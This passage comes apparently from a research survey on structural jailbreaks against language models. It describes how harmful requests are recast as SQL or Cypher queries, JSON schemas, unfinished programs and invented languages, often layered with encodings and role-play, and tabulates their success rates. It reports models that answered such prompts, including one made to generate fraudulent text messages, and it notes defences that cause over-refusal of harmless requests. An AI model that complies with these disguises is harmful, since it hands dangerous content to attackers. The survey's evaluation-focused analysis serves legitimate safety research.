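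Older classifications have no obvious place for structural attacks. Chao and colleagues divided jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks. Prompt-level attacks use meaningful prose and resemble social engineering. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses nearly the same division. An attack written as a database query fits neither category well, because it is readable and needs no optimisation but isn't persuasive prose. The survey by Xu and colleagues groups code templates and query languages with persuasion and role-play as human-designed "strategies", and puts ciphers in a separate class of attacks on model "flaws".

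Even the established labels are unreliable. Chao and colleagues presented PAIR as a prompt-level method, but Pratap and colleagues list it among the token-level attacks. To compare success rates between papers, a reader has to look at what each attack did to the prompt.

### Cases near the boundary

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it reads as fluent, ordinary language and contains no short stretch of text whose removal would make it fail. The second condition also helps identify structural attacks. Deleting a GCG suffix leaves the plain request, which the model will probably refuse. The SQL query has no such detachable part, because deleting the clause about France also deletes part of the request.

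StructuralSleight's basic attack is harder to classify, because removing the template leaves the request in its original words. In this respect, the attack resembles an optimised suffix more than it resembles StructTransform. Unlike an optimised suffix, however, the added text is readable, specifies how the model should lay out its answer, and doesn't have to be found through a token-by-token search.

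Character encoding is harder to classify. Yoosuf and colleagues treat it as a content transformation, although a sentence in base64 looks even less like natural language than SQL does. Their choice can be defended because an encoder replaces characters by a fixed rule, regardless of meaning, and decoding restores the original sentence with its grammar intact. Turning the sentence into SQL, by contrast, requires some understanding of it.

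Other researchers classify attacks by appearance. *JailBound* (2026) puts base64 and unusual formatting in the same class. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) calls both ciphers and code templates "syntactic" because both hide the request in a non-standard representation. Classifying them this way may suit defenders better, because they have to work from what they can see. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defences, separates attacks that visibly manipulate structure from those that keep the prose coherent and change how the model interprets it.

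Yoosuf and colleagues also defend their distinction with evidence that safety training works reasonably well against content transformations. That evidence is weak for encoding. Encoded requests succeeded only 5% of the time on Llama 3.2-90B, but the model refused just 9% of them. In most cases it neither refused nor gave a harmful answer, which is a sign of limited ability rather than good safety training.

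Both papers exclude role-play from the structural class. If a user asks the model to play a geography teacher who names three French rivers, the request is still in ordinary prose. But structured prompts often involve pretence too. A model that answers an SQL query without a database is in effect pretending to be one. Yoosuf and colleagues chose a role-play prompt in which the model acts as a web server, partly because it fitted their structured requests.

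Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that most attacks exploit conflicts between the norms that developers train into a model, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This offers a different way to sort attacks. A role-play scene and a half-filled table could belong in the same category, since each gives the model an apparently legitimate task to help with.

Whether a change of tense is structural depends on the definition. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many models answer harmful requests when the attacker puts them in the past tense. In a harmless example, "How do I bake sourdough?" becomes "How did people bake sourdough?" The new question is still natural language, so it is a content transformation under StructTransform's main definition. But StructTransform also counts "any transformation affecting the structure and syntax" as structural, which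 would include changes of tense and arguably translation. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence called Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites incoming prompts in several ways and treats tense as a word-level change and format as a structure-level one.

The past tense probably changes the meaning of a request as well as its grammar. The first sourdough question is a request for instructions, while the second could be about history. The future tense worked less well on all ten models, though it should have worked equally well if only verb form mattered. OpenAI's o1 models sometimes flagged a request as possibly harmful in their reasoning summaries but answered anyway because it referred to the past. Some of their answers fit the reworded question but not the original request, such as general advice on how to write an article when the attacker wanted the article itself.

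An attack that only moves an adversarial suffix is easier to classify. It is still a token-level attack, because the request keeps its wording and form and the attack relies on tokens selected by a search. This applies to the work of Eddoubi and colleagues, who tried GCG strings at both ends of the prompt, although they refer to the "structural placement" of adversarial tokens. It also applies when Jeong and colleagues insert such tokens into the middle of a request, even though this breaks up the sentence.

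*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that falls between token-level and prompt-level methods. Its prompts are readable, but one or two unrelated words replace the key words. The attack changes the vocabulary but not the syntax or format, so it isn't structural under either of the main definitions.

Attackers can combine these methods. The headline success rates in both *StructTransform* and *StructuralSleight* come from prompts that combine a structured format with an encoding, and *StructTransform* also adds role-play. Someone who counts encodings as structural could credit the whole result to structure. Under the papers' own definitions, only the tests that use a structured format by itself isolate the effect of changing the structure.

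## How success is measured against refusal

A model may misread a structured prompt or answer it harmlessly, so an attack can avoid a refusal without getting a harmful answer. Yoosuf and colleagues therefore measure refusals and harmful answers separately. They also count how many prompts the attacker had to send.

### The formulas

Let $Q$ be the set of harmful requests. For each request $q$, $s(q)$ is 1 if at least one attempt gets a harmful, relevant answer, and 0 if every attempt fails. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over requests:

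$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} s(q)$$

The refusal rate (RR) is an average over prompts. $P_q$ is the set of prompts that the attacker made from request $q$, and $r(p)$ is 1 if the model explicitly declined prompt $p$:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{p \in P_q} r(p)}{\sum_{q \in Q} |P_q|}$$

The success rate counts requests and the refusal rate counts prompts, so the two can add up to more than 100%. Llama 3.2-90B refused 65.4% of the prompts from an older collection of 29 rewordings and encodings, but the collection still succeeded on 90.6% of requests because only one of the 29 had to work for each request.

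Query efficiency ($E$) is the average number of prompts, $e(q)$, that the attacker sent before succeeding. It covers only $Q_s$, the requests on which the attack eventually succeeded:

$$E = \frac{1}{|Q_s|} \sum_{q \in Q_s} e(q)$$

A low average number of attempts per successful request is good for the attacker, but it can mislead because it ignores the requests where the attack failed. A JSON attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.7 attempts when it succeeded, but it succeeded on only 17% of requests. If the attacker used all ten permitted attempts on each failed request, the attack took about 50 prompts per success.

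*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the success rate as the share of individual prompts that succeed. If an attacker sends ten prompts for a single request and one works, the success rate is 100% by StructTransform's formula and 10% by HarmBench's.

### The test sets

StructTransform also takes its requests from HarmBench. To build HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote by hand 510 requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Two hundred of these are "standard" requests, which are short, self-contained text. The rest ask for copyrighted material or come with a background passage or an image. The researchers set aside 100 requests for developing attacks and defences, and asked that nobody tune a method on the other 410. StructTransform uses the 159 standard requests among those 410. With 159 requests,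 chance alone can move a success rate near 50% by about eight points either way.

StructuralSleight (Li et al.) tests its attacks on all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which Zou et al. published with GCG. Its main comparison with older methods, however, covers only 50 of those requests and takes the older methods' results from other papers. On GPT-4o, its best type of attack succeeded on 98% of the requests, and an older method called TAP succeeded on 94%. That is a difference of two requests, and the papers may not have used the same judge to decide which attacks succeeded.

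A test set can also contain requests that aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked through 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier jailbreak study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't. In the earlier study, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests had succeeded without any attack.

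Sending the requests without modification is a quick way to check a test set, and HarmBench does fairly well on this check. Its standard requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 7.5% on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-90B.

### Four possible outcomes

The difference between "not refused" and "harmful" is clearest in StructTransform's test of encoded requests on Llama 3.2-90B, where the model refused only 8.6% of requests but the attack succeeded on just 5.4%. According to Yoosuf and colleagues, the model usually decoded the text and did nothing more. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a success would give the attack a success rate of 91.4%.

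To tell the possible outcomes apart, suppose a developer has trained a model never to name French rivers, and an attacker sends it an encoded version of "List three rivers in France".

| Outcome | Example of a reply | Success? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about French rivers." | No | Yes |
| Misunderstanding | The decoded question, with no answer | No | No |
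| Harmless answer | A general explanation of how rivers form | No | No |
| Harmful answer | The Loire, the Seine and the Dordogne | Yes | No |

StructTransform's formulas don't distinguish between a model misunderstanding the prompt and giving a harmless answer, but protection that comes from misunderstanding is likely to disappear as models improve. A model that understands the prompt and keeps its answer general may be doing what its developer intended.

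Other classifications have gaps too. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, so a reply that misunderstands the request has no obvious category. Most of its measures merge refusal with safe compliance, because the line between them depends on the judge, for instance when an answer opens with a safety warning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that "pseudo-compliance", in which a model seems to comply but doesn't, is common even when the request looks harmful but isn't. The paper had to define compliance more strictly to catch such replies.

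### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If an attack has probability $p$ of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An attack that works 30% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Even for an attack that works 5% of the time, that chance is about 40%.

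Chouldechova and colleagues show how badly unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. An earlier paper reported that its attack, which samples many answers under different settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But the sampling attack had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. Over 392 attempts, a request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one.

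They also sent requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge considered harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with about the same number of attempts but a different judge. Both figures are probably too high because the 160 requests included the question about dating apps. Still, most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from trying 50 times.

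StructTransform's benchmark sends each request in eight different structures. Averaged over the models tested, a single version succeeded 47.56% of the time, and at least one of the eight succeeded 93.46% of the time. Eight independent attacks with the average success rate would have reached 99.4%, and four would have reached 92.4%, so the eight versions together did about as well as four independent attacks. Some of the shortfall from 99.4% may come from averaging over strong and weak models.

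Yoosuf and colleagues' results show that the different versions often fail on different requests, so an attacker gains by trying several. Their paper says the versions succeed on disjoint sets of requests, but these sets must overlap, because each of the eight attacks succeeds on nearly half of the requests.

Each new version of an attack adds less when the remaining requests are the hard ones. Against OpenAI's o1, Yoosuf and colleagues tried each new version only on the requests on which the earlier ones had failed. The cumulative success rate rose from 46.5% to 66%, then 73%, then 78%. Four independent attacks as strong as the first would have reached 92%, although the later versions may have been weaker.

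In the extreme case, an attack might always work on 30% of requests and never on the rest, so its success rate would be 30% after one attempt and still 30% after ten. Converting between single-attempt and ten-attempt rates therefore requires knowing how success varies between requests. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack prompt many times and recording how often it works, which distinguishes a reliable prompt from one that worked by chance.

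Most of StructTransform's comparisons allow the other attacks more attempts per request than the structural attacks. The structural attacks had ten, while PAIR had up to 25 and the older collection of encodings and rewordings had 29. This makes the structural attacks' higher success rates on most models more impressive. The plain request, however, had only one attempt, on models set to always output their most probable token, so the experiments don't show how often it would have succeeded with ten attempts and some randomness.

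Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is reasonable when the attacker is patient and can recognise a good answer. But an attacker who knows no chemistry might get ten different recipes and not know which one works.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model. StructTransform uses HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Two people checked the judge by reviewing 100 answers from the experiments. The judge marked 62 as harmful, and the reviewers marked 63 and 56.

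The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more answers than their similar totals suggest. Yoosuf and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, as 0.637 for one reviewer and 0.588 for the other. These values imply that the judge agreed with the first reviewer on 83 of the 100 answers and with the second on 80. It marked as harmful 8 of the 37 answers that the first reviewer considered harmless, and 13 of the 44 that the second did. Some of these are probably close calls on which people would also disagree.

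Li and colleagues tested their judges on a deliberately difficult set of 520 GPT-4 responses to heavily obfuscated structural prompts. The weakest judge matched the human labels on 65.38% of them. The best, GPT-4o with a refined scoring scale, matched on 455, or 87.5%, partly because it extracted the content from the surrounding brackets and labels before judging it. If all 65 of its errors were in the same direction, they would shift the measured success rate by 12.5 points. Li and colleagues chose this judge because it scored highest on these same responses, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

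How much the errors matter depends on their direction. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. For a single attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

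In one example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rate is 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This can happen if the judge catches more of the first model's harmful answers but also wrongly flags more of its harmless ones. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

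False alarms distort results much more when an attack gets repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time. After ten attempts, it would record a success on 40% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With an error rate of 20%, close to that implied by StructTransform's human check, it would do so on 89%. The real effect must be smaller, because judges rarely misread plain refusals, their errors tend to recur on similar answers, and both reviewers agreed that most of the sampled answers were harmful. But false alarms could easily have added several percentage points to the ten-attempt results.

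In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing automatic judges overstated success compared with human raters, and they built a better one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a version of that judge to select 6,642 apparently harmful answers from four open models under several attacks. Human readers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the scores both support 22%.) On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's judge scored as low as 45% in one test.

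The paper's title slightly overstates the problem. The paper's sample contains only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the easy refusals that judges usually get right. But studies report flagged answers as successes, so those are the answers that matter for measuring attacks. In one comparison, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

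None of those attacks was structural, and structured answers could mislead a judge in the other direction. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points, and laying out an answer as database rows is a large change of style. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length also mattered with older judges, which searched for refusal phrases. Changing the number of tokens a model could write changed success rates by up to 30%.

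StructTransform's refusal rates come from a different model, WildGuard, whose training has a known flaw. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,286 of its training responses to harmful requests. About half were refusals, and none of them were labelled harmful. WildGuard and several similar models seem to have learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, and can label a harmful answer as safe if it contains such wording. The wording can also make WildGuard label a reply as a refusal when the model complied. Since StructTransform uses a separate judge for harm, the flaw affects its refusal rates more than its success rates. A reply that apologises and then helps could count as both a refusal and a success. WildGuard might also miss an unusual refusal, such as a table whose cells the model deliberately left blank.

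### Whether the answer is any use

A judge can recognise that an answer looks harmful without knowing whether it is correct. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* explicitly ignore correctness, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counts as harmful. Labelling this way is a sensible test of whether the model was willing to help, but a poor measure of how dangerous the answer is.

Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks which get past a model's refusals also tend to make it less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss using questions with known answers. They took harmless questions in mathematics and biology and made models refuse them, either through a standing instruction or through fine-tuning. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. If $U_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $U_J$ is the accuracy of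 the answers that the jailbreak obtained, the tax is the fraction of accuracy lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}$$

$U_J$ leaves out refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers and not how often the attack gets one.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. On school mathematics problems, PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced accuracy very little. Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban didn't reduce it at all, so the loss came from the jailbreaks and not from the training to refuse. Across the attacks, a high success rate didn't predict a small loss of accuracy.

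In another test, the researchers left the model's own safety training in place and reworded math problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. The control used the same problems with harmless oddities such as unicorns. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the dangerous-sounding problems, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26% compared with the control.

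Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable ones do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. The earlier study used different attacks and compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, a much narrower range of ability. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study were ciphers, which the weaker models often couldn't decode.

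The tax was also higher on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on a set of difficult science questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recalling facts about biology. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more.

Neither study tested requests rewritten as queries or data formats. The results for ciphers suggest that the tax on a structural attack would depend on how easily the model reads the format, and would be small for a strong model and a familiar format such as SQL. Researchers could easily check this by rewriting ordinary mathematics problems as queries and counting how many the model still solves.

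### Models that answer safely instead of refusing

Newer safety training makes refusal a less reliable sign of safety. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion, which encourages the model to give general information where a full answer would be dangerous. These answers are neither refusals nor harmful, so a model that gives them instead of refusing will have a lower refusal rate without being less safe.

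Such an answer is also hard to distinguish from a refusal. When asked for the fireworks calculations that o3 had supplied, GPT-5 apologised and withheld the figures, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Judges might reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal or a safe answer.

Yuan and colleagues instead mark each answer as safe or unsafe, then grade it. Safe answers get a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal at the bottom, and unsafe answers get one of four grades for the severity of the harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate would count all these unsafe answers equally. The prompts contained no jailbreaks, however, so the result doesn't show how severe GPT-5's failures are under attack.

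StructTransform attacks models from 2024, when refusal was still the usual goal of safety training, so a low refusal rate was a fairly good sign that an attack had got around that training. The same rate on GPT-5 or a later model would be much harder to interpret. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by declining harmless requests, a common side effect of defences, so a high rate doesn't prove that its safety training is good.

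### What a fair comparison reports

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define success before testing, check that their requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. A fair comparison would also give every method, including the plain request, the same number of attempts and report the success rate after the first and last attempts. For structural attacks, the comparison should also separate misunderstandings from harmless answers and measure the jailbreak tax of each format. The two main studies do some of this.

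| | Yoosuf and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for comparison | Yes, with one attempt | Yes, on the subset of 50 |
| Equal attempts for rival methods | No, rivals usually had more | No, results copied from other papers |
| Human check of the judge | 100 answers, two reviewers | 520 answers, all from GPT-4 |
| Judge's errors for each model and attack | No | No |
| Refusals reported separately | Yes | No |
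| Misunderstandings reported separately | No, only noted in passing | No |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | No | No |

The easiest missing comparison to add is with the plain request. It would only require sending each plain request ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and scoring the responses with the same judge.

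## Requests recast as data, queries, code and diagrams

Most structural attacks turn a request into a form to fill in, a query to answer or a program to finish. In each case, the part the model has to supply is the answer to the original request.

A form has labels and blanks. Someone who wants a pancake recipe could draw a flowchart whose first box reads "make pancakes" and leave the boxes for ingredients and steps empty. A query asks for records, and the model writes them out. An unfinished program might contain a function with a name and a comment but no code:

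```python
def french_rivers():
    """Return the names of three rivers in France."""
```

Coding assistants complete functions like this all the time, and a model can complete this one only by naming three rivers.

A flowchart or an empty function doesn't specify what the model should do with it, so the attacker usually adds an instruction in ordinary language, such as to fill in the blanks. In at least one attack, these instructions account for more of the success than the structure does.

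### Forms with blanks

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of forms. They put every AdvBench request into each of StructuralSleight's 12 templates and sent each version once to each of six models from 2024 or earlier, at first with no further disguise. The table gives the average success rate for each family of three templates. "Data structures" are trees, graphs and data dictionaries, "diagrams" are mind maps, flowcharts and sequence diagrams, and "code and markup" covers Python classes, JSON and XML.

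| Model | Data structures | Code and markup | Diagrams | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 9.5% | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| Claude 2.0 | 13.4% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Structure alone worked well only on GPT-3.5. The best template for GPT-4o, a graph, had a 37.7% success rate, and the best for Claude 3 Opus, a Python class, had 1.7%. Both rates are still higher than that of the plain wording, which never succeeded on any of the six models when tested on a subset of 50 requests.

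Success rates can vary widely within a family of templates, so an average for "code and markup" is a poor guide to how a model handles any particular format. On GPT-4, the Python class succeeded 28.1% of the time, and no other template exceeded 5%. XML, which is in the same family as the Python class, never succeeded on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

Li and colleagues then took the best template from each family for each model and disguised the request inside it in one of six ways. Five disguises scramble or encode the characters, and the sixth buries the request in a list of unrelated tasks. Finally, they combined a character disguise with the task list. The next table shows the best result at each stage.

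| Model | Structure alone | With one disguise | With both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 17.5% | 95.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.7% | 82.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4% | 92.3% | 46.0% |

The middle column shows the success rate for the best of 24 combinations, chosen using the same requests it was scored on. The average over all 24 was 61% on GPT-4o and 32% on Claude 3 Opus. An attacker who didn't know which disguise worked best on the target would have to test them to find out.

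The choice of disguise mattered far more than the choice of structure. On Llama 3 70B, the four families of structure had average success rates between 25.9% and 26.7% once the request was disguised, while the averages for the five character disguises ranged from 0.3% to 81%. A disguise that worked on one model often failed on another. The encoding behind the 94.6% on GPT-4o succeeded at most 1.5% of the time on Claude 3 Opus. Li and colleagues report a separate ablation in which the structure was also necessary, so the high figures are for encoded requests inside a template, but the template's shape seems to make little difference.

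Adding a second disguise lowered the best result on all five models. Li and colleagues think the prompts became too complicated for the models to follow. The two Claude models rejected most prompts that used the task list, which never succeeded more than 7.5% of the time, so adding it to a good encoding may also have brought the refusals back. The study doesn't report the refusal rates needed to check this.

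StructuralSleight's comparison with older attacks is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The results for the older attacks come from other papers, and on GPT-4, StructuralSleight's best result on the 50-request subset (56%) was below those for PAIR (60%) and TAP (90%).

### Data formats and query languages

StructTransform uses a helper model to rewrite the request so that the original sentence disappears. The success rates without any disguise are much higher. Yoosuf and colleagues tested two formats, JSON and SQL, on four models from 2024. The JSON version is a schema, a formal description of what the data must contain, and the target model has to produce data that fits it.

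| Model | Plain request | JSON | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2-90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 62.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% |

(The paper's text and tables sometimes disagree. For JSON on Llama 3.2-3B, the text has 86.5%, while the 83.7% here comes from the table.)

The structured versions had up to ten attempts, while the plain request had one. If the plain request had an independent 0.6% chance of success on Claude each time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 6% of the time. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the 88.7% success rate for SQL, but they could explain part of the much smaller gain from JSON.

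Claude refused 81.0% of the JSON prompts but only 7.9% of the SQL prompts. GPT-4o refused 39.6% and 1.2%, respectively. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON already appears in public collections of jailbreaks, so developers have probably trained their models to refuse harmful requests in it. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

To find more formats, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose 15 and rank them. They tested the top four on Claude: the graph-database query language Cypher and the data formats YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers (Protobuf). They also tested two languages that models had invented. The table includes the earlier results for JSON and SQL, and the results of adding an encoding and a role-play scene.

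| Format, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success alone | Refused | Success with encoding and role-play | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 88.7% | 7.9% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Cypher | 82.4% | 20.0% | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| Protobuf | 27.7% | 57.2% | 69.8% | 2.3% |
| Symlogix (invented by GPT-4o) | 23.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 16.4% |
| JSON | 17.0% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 2.9% |
| XML | 14.5% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 16.5% |
| YAML | 12.6% | 56.7% | 39.0% | 56.7% |
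| Sylph (invented by Claude) | 9.4% | 83.8% | 48.4% | 11.6% |

Without the extra layers, attacks in the two query languages succeeded more than 80% of the time, and attacks in the four data formats less than 30%. Claude may have learned to resist JSON from old jailbreaks, and that training may have carried over to similar formats such as Protobuf, which few jailbreaks use. Or queries may draw out answers more readily because they ask for contents, while a schema only describes them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

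Yoosuf and colleagues conclude that developers may have to train models on each structure separately. Their SQL results support this, since whatever protected Claude against JSON did not protect it against SQL. But if refusal did spread from JSON to XML, YAML and Protobuf, developers may be able to cover a family of formats by training on one or two of them.

In at least one case, the answers were good enough to be harmful. Using the JSON attack on the small Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers generated 1,000 fraudulent text messages with 100 calls to the model. A classifier trained to detect such messages did much worse on these than on earlier collections. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.94 to 0.61.

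### Invented languages

No training data contains Sylph or Symlogix, so every prompt had to define the language, including its operators, and give some worked examples. This made each prompt more than 800 tokens long.

On Llama 3.2-90B, attacks in Sylph succeeded on 71.1% of requests and attacks in Symlogix on 85.5%. (The text gives 80.5% for Symlogix, but the table lists that figure for a different version of the attack.) On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the invented languages did little better than XML or YAML. Claude, which had created Sylph, refused 84% of the prompts written in it.

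On Claude, the invented languages were far less successful than SQL, which every large model has seen in quantity. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not all that matters. The language definition may have made the prompt look suspicious, or Claude may have learned too little of the language to answer well, though the high refusal rate makes this less likely. The most successful formats on Claude were ones it knew well from programming but had apparently not learned to refuse requests in. Two invented languages are a small sample, however, and an attacker can have a model write another in minutes.

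### Adding encodings and role-play

Encoding and role-play are content transformations, and on their own they did poorly. Yoosuf and colleagues separated the contributions of the different layers on Llama 3.2-90B:

| Layers | Success | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 17.5% | 84.4% |
| Encoding | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Encoding and role-play | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| JSON | 78.6% | 19.4% |
| JSON and role-play | 78.5% | 21.9% |
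| JSON and encoding | 91.0% | 1.3% |
| JSON, encoding and role-play | 94.3% | 0.0% |

On Llama, adding role-play to JSON did not raise the success rate and adding an encoding raised it by about 12 points, so most of the success came from the JSON. The balance must have been different on Claude, where JSON succeeded 17.0% of the time alone and 93.7% with both extra layers. The researchers published no such breakdown for Claude, so how much each layer contributed to the rise is unknown. Claude refused most JSON prompts and, judging by its results on an older collection of disguises, most encoded and role-played prompts too, but the combination usually succeeded. StructuralSleight reported a similar pattern on Claude 3 Opus, where structure alone nearly always failed and structure with an encoding often succeeded.

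Adding layers didn't always raise the success rate. SQL on GPT-4o fell from 96.2% to 90.6% with encoding and role-play, and Sylph on Llama 3.2-90B fell from 71.1% to 38.4%. Llama refused only 17% of the layered Sylph prompts, and Yoosuf and colleagues found from reading the answers that the model often couldn't interpret them. They attributed the combined attacks' failures mainly to the helper's rewriting. Templates they wrote by hand for these cases did get harmful answers, so a more careful attacker could probably do better than the published figures.

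### Queries and unfinished programs

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found much the same with queries in *Making Them a Malicious Database*. In their attack, QueryAttack, a language model first picks out what the request asks for, what it concerns and a harmless-sounding category where such information might be found. A program then puts these into a query template. The researchers wrote templates in the style of nine languages and formats, including SQL, Python, Java and web addresses. The prompt also explains how to read the query, presents the exchange as educational and gives examples, so the experiments don't test structure alone.

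When only answers with the highest harm score counted as successes, the best single style succeeded on 90.6% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, and at least one style succeeded on 96.4%. On OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, at least one style succeeded on 50% of the requests in a subset of 50.

On Llama 3.1-70B, the templates based on SQL and web addresses met more refusals than the others. Zou, Xiao and colleagues suggest that these two look more like natural language. That explanation makes sense for SQL, which has English keywords, but hardly for web addresses. On Llama 3.2-90B, Yoosuf and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with fewer refusals for SQL than for JSON. Evidently, the strength of an SQL attack in one paper doesn't carry over to another, and the wording around the query also matters.

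Code completion goes further because the model must write something new inside a structure that looks like ordinary work. *EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) states the request as an equation whose unknown is the method for reaching a goal, then places the equation inside an unfinished program that is supposed to solve it. With one attempt per request, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 97.6% on average across five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That average excludes Llama 3.1-405B, on which the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time and the best of 15 rival attacks only 27.5%. Such a large model can surely read a simple equation and a short program, so its resistance probably comes from its safety training.

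*CodeMimicry* replaces the fixed template with an attacking model that writes a new unfinished program for each request, reads the target's reply and tries again, up to five times. Its tests on 50 AdvBench requests also included EquaCode and two older code attacks, CodeAttack and CodeChameleon.

| Target | CodeAttack | EquaCode | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 82% | 94% | 90% |
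| GPT-5 (chat version) | 6% | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 24% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

CodeMimicry's first attempt succeeded on an average of 75.5% of requests across eight models, so most of its success didn't depend on feedback. The choice of programming language made little difference on Llama 3.3-70B, where programs in Python, Julia, Go and Java each succeeded on 96% or 98% of requests.

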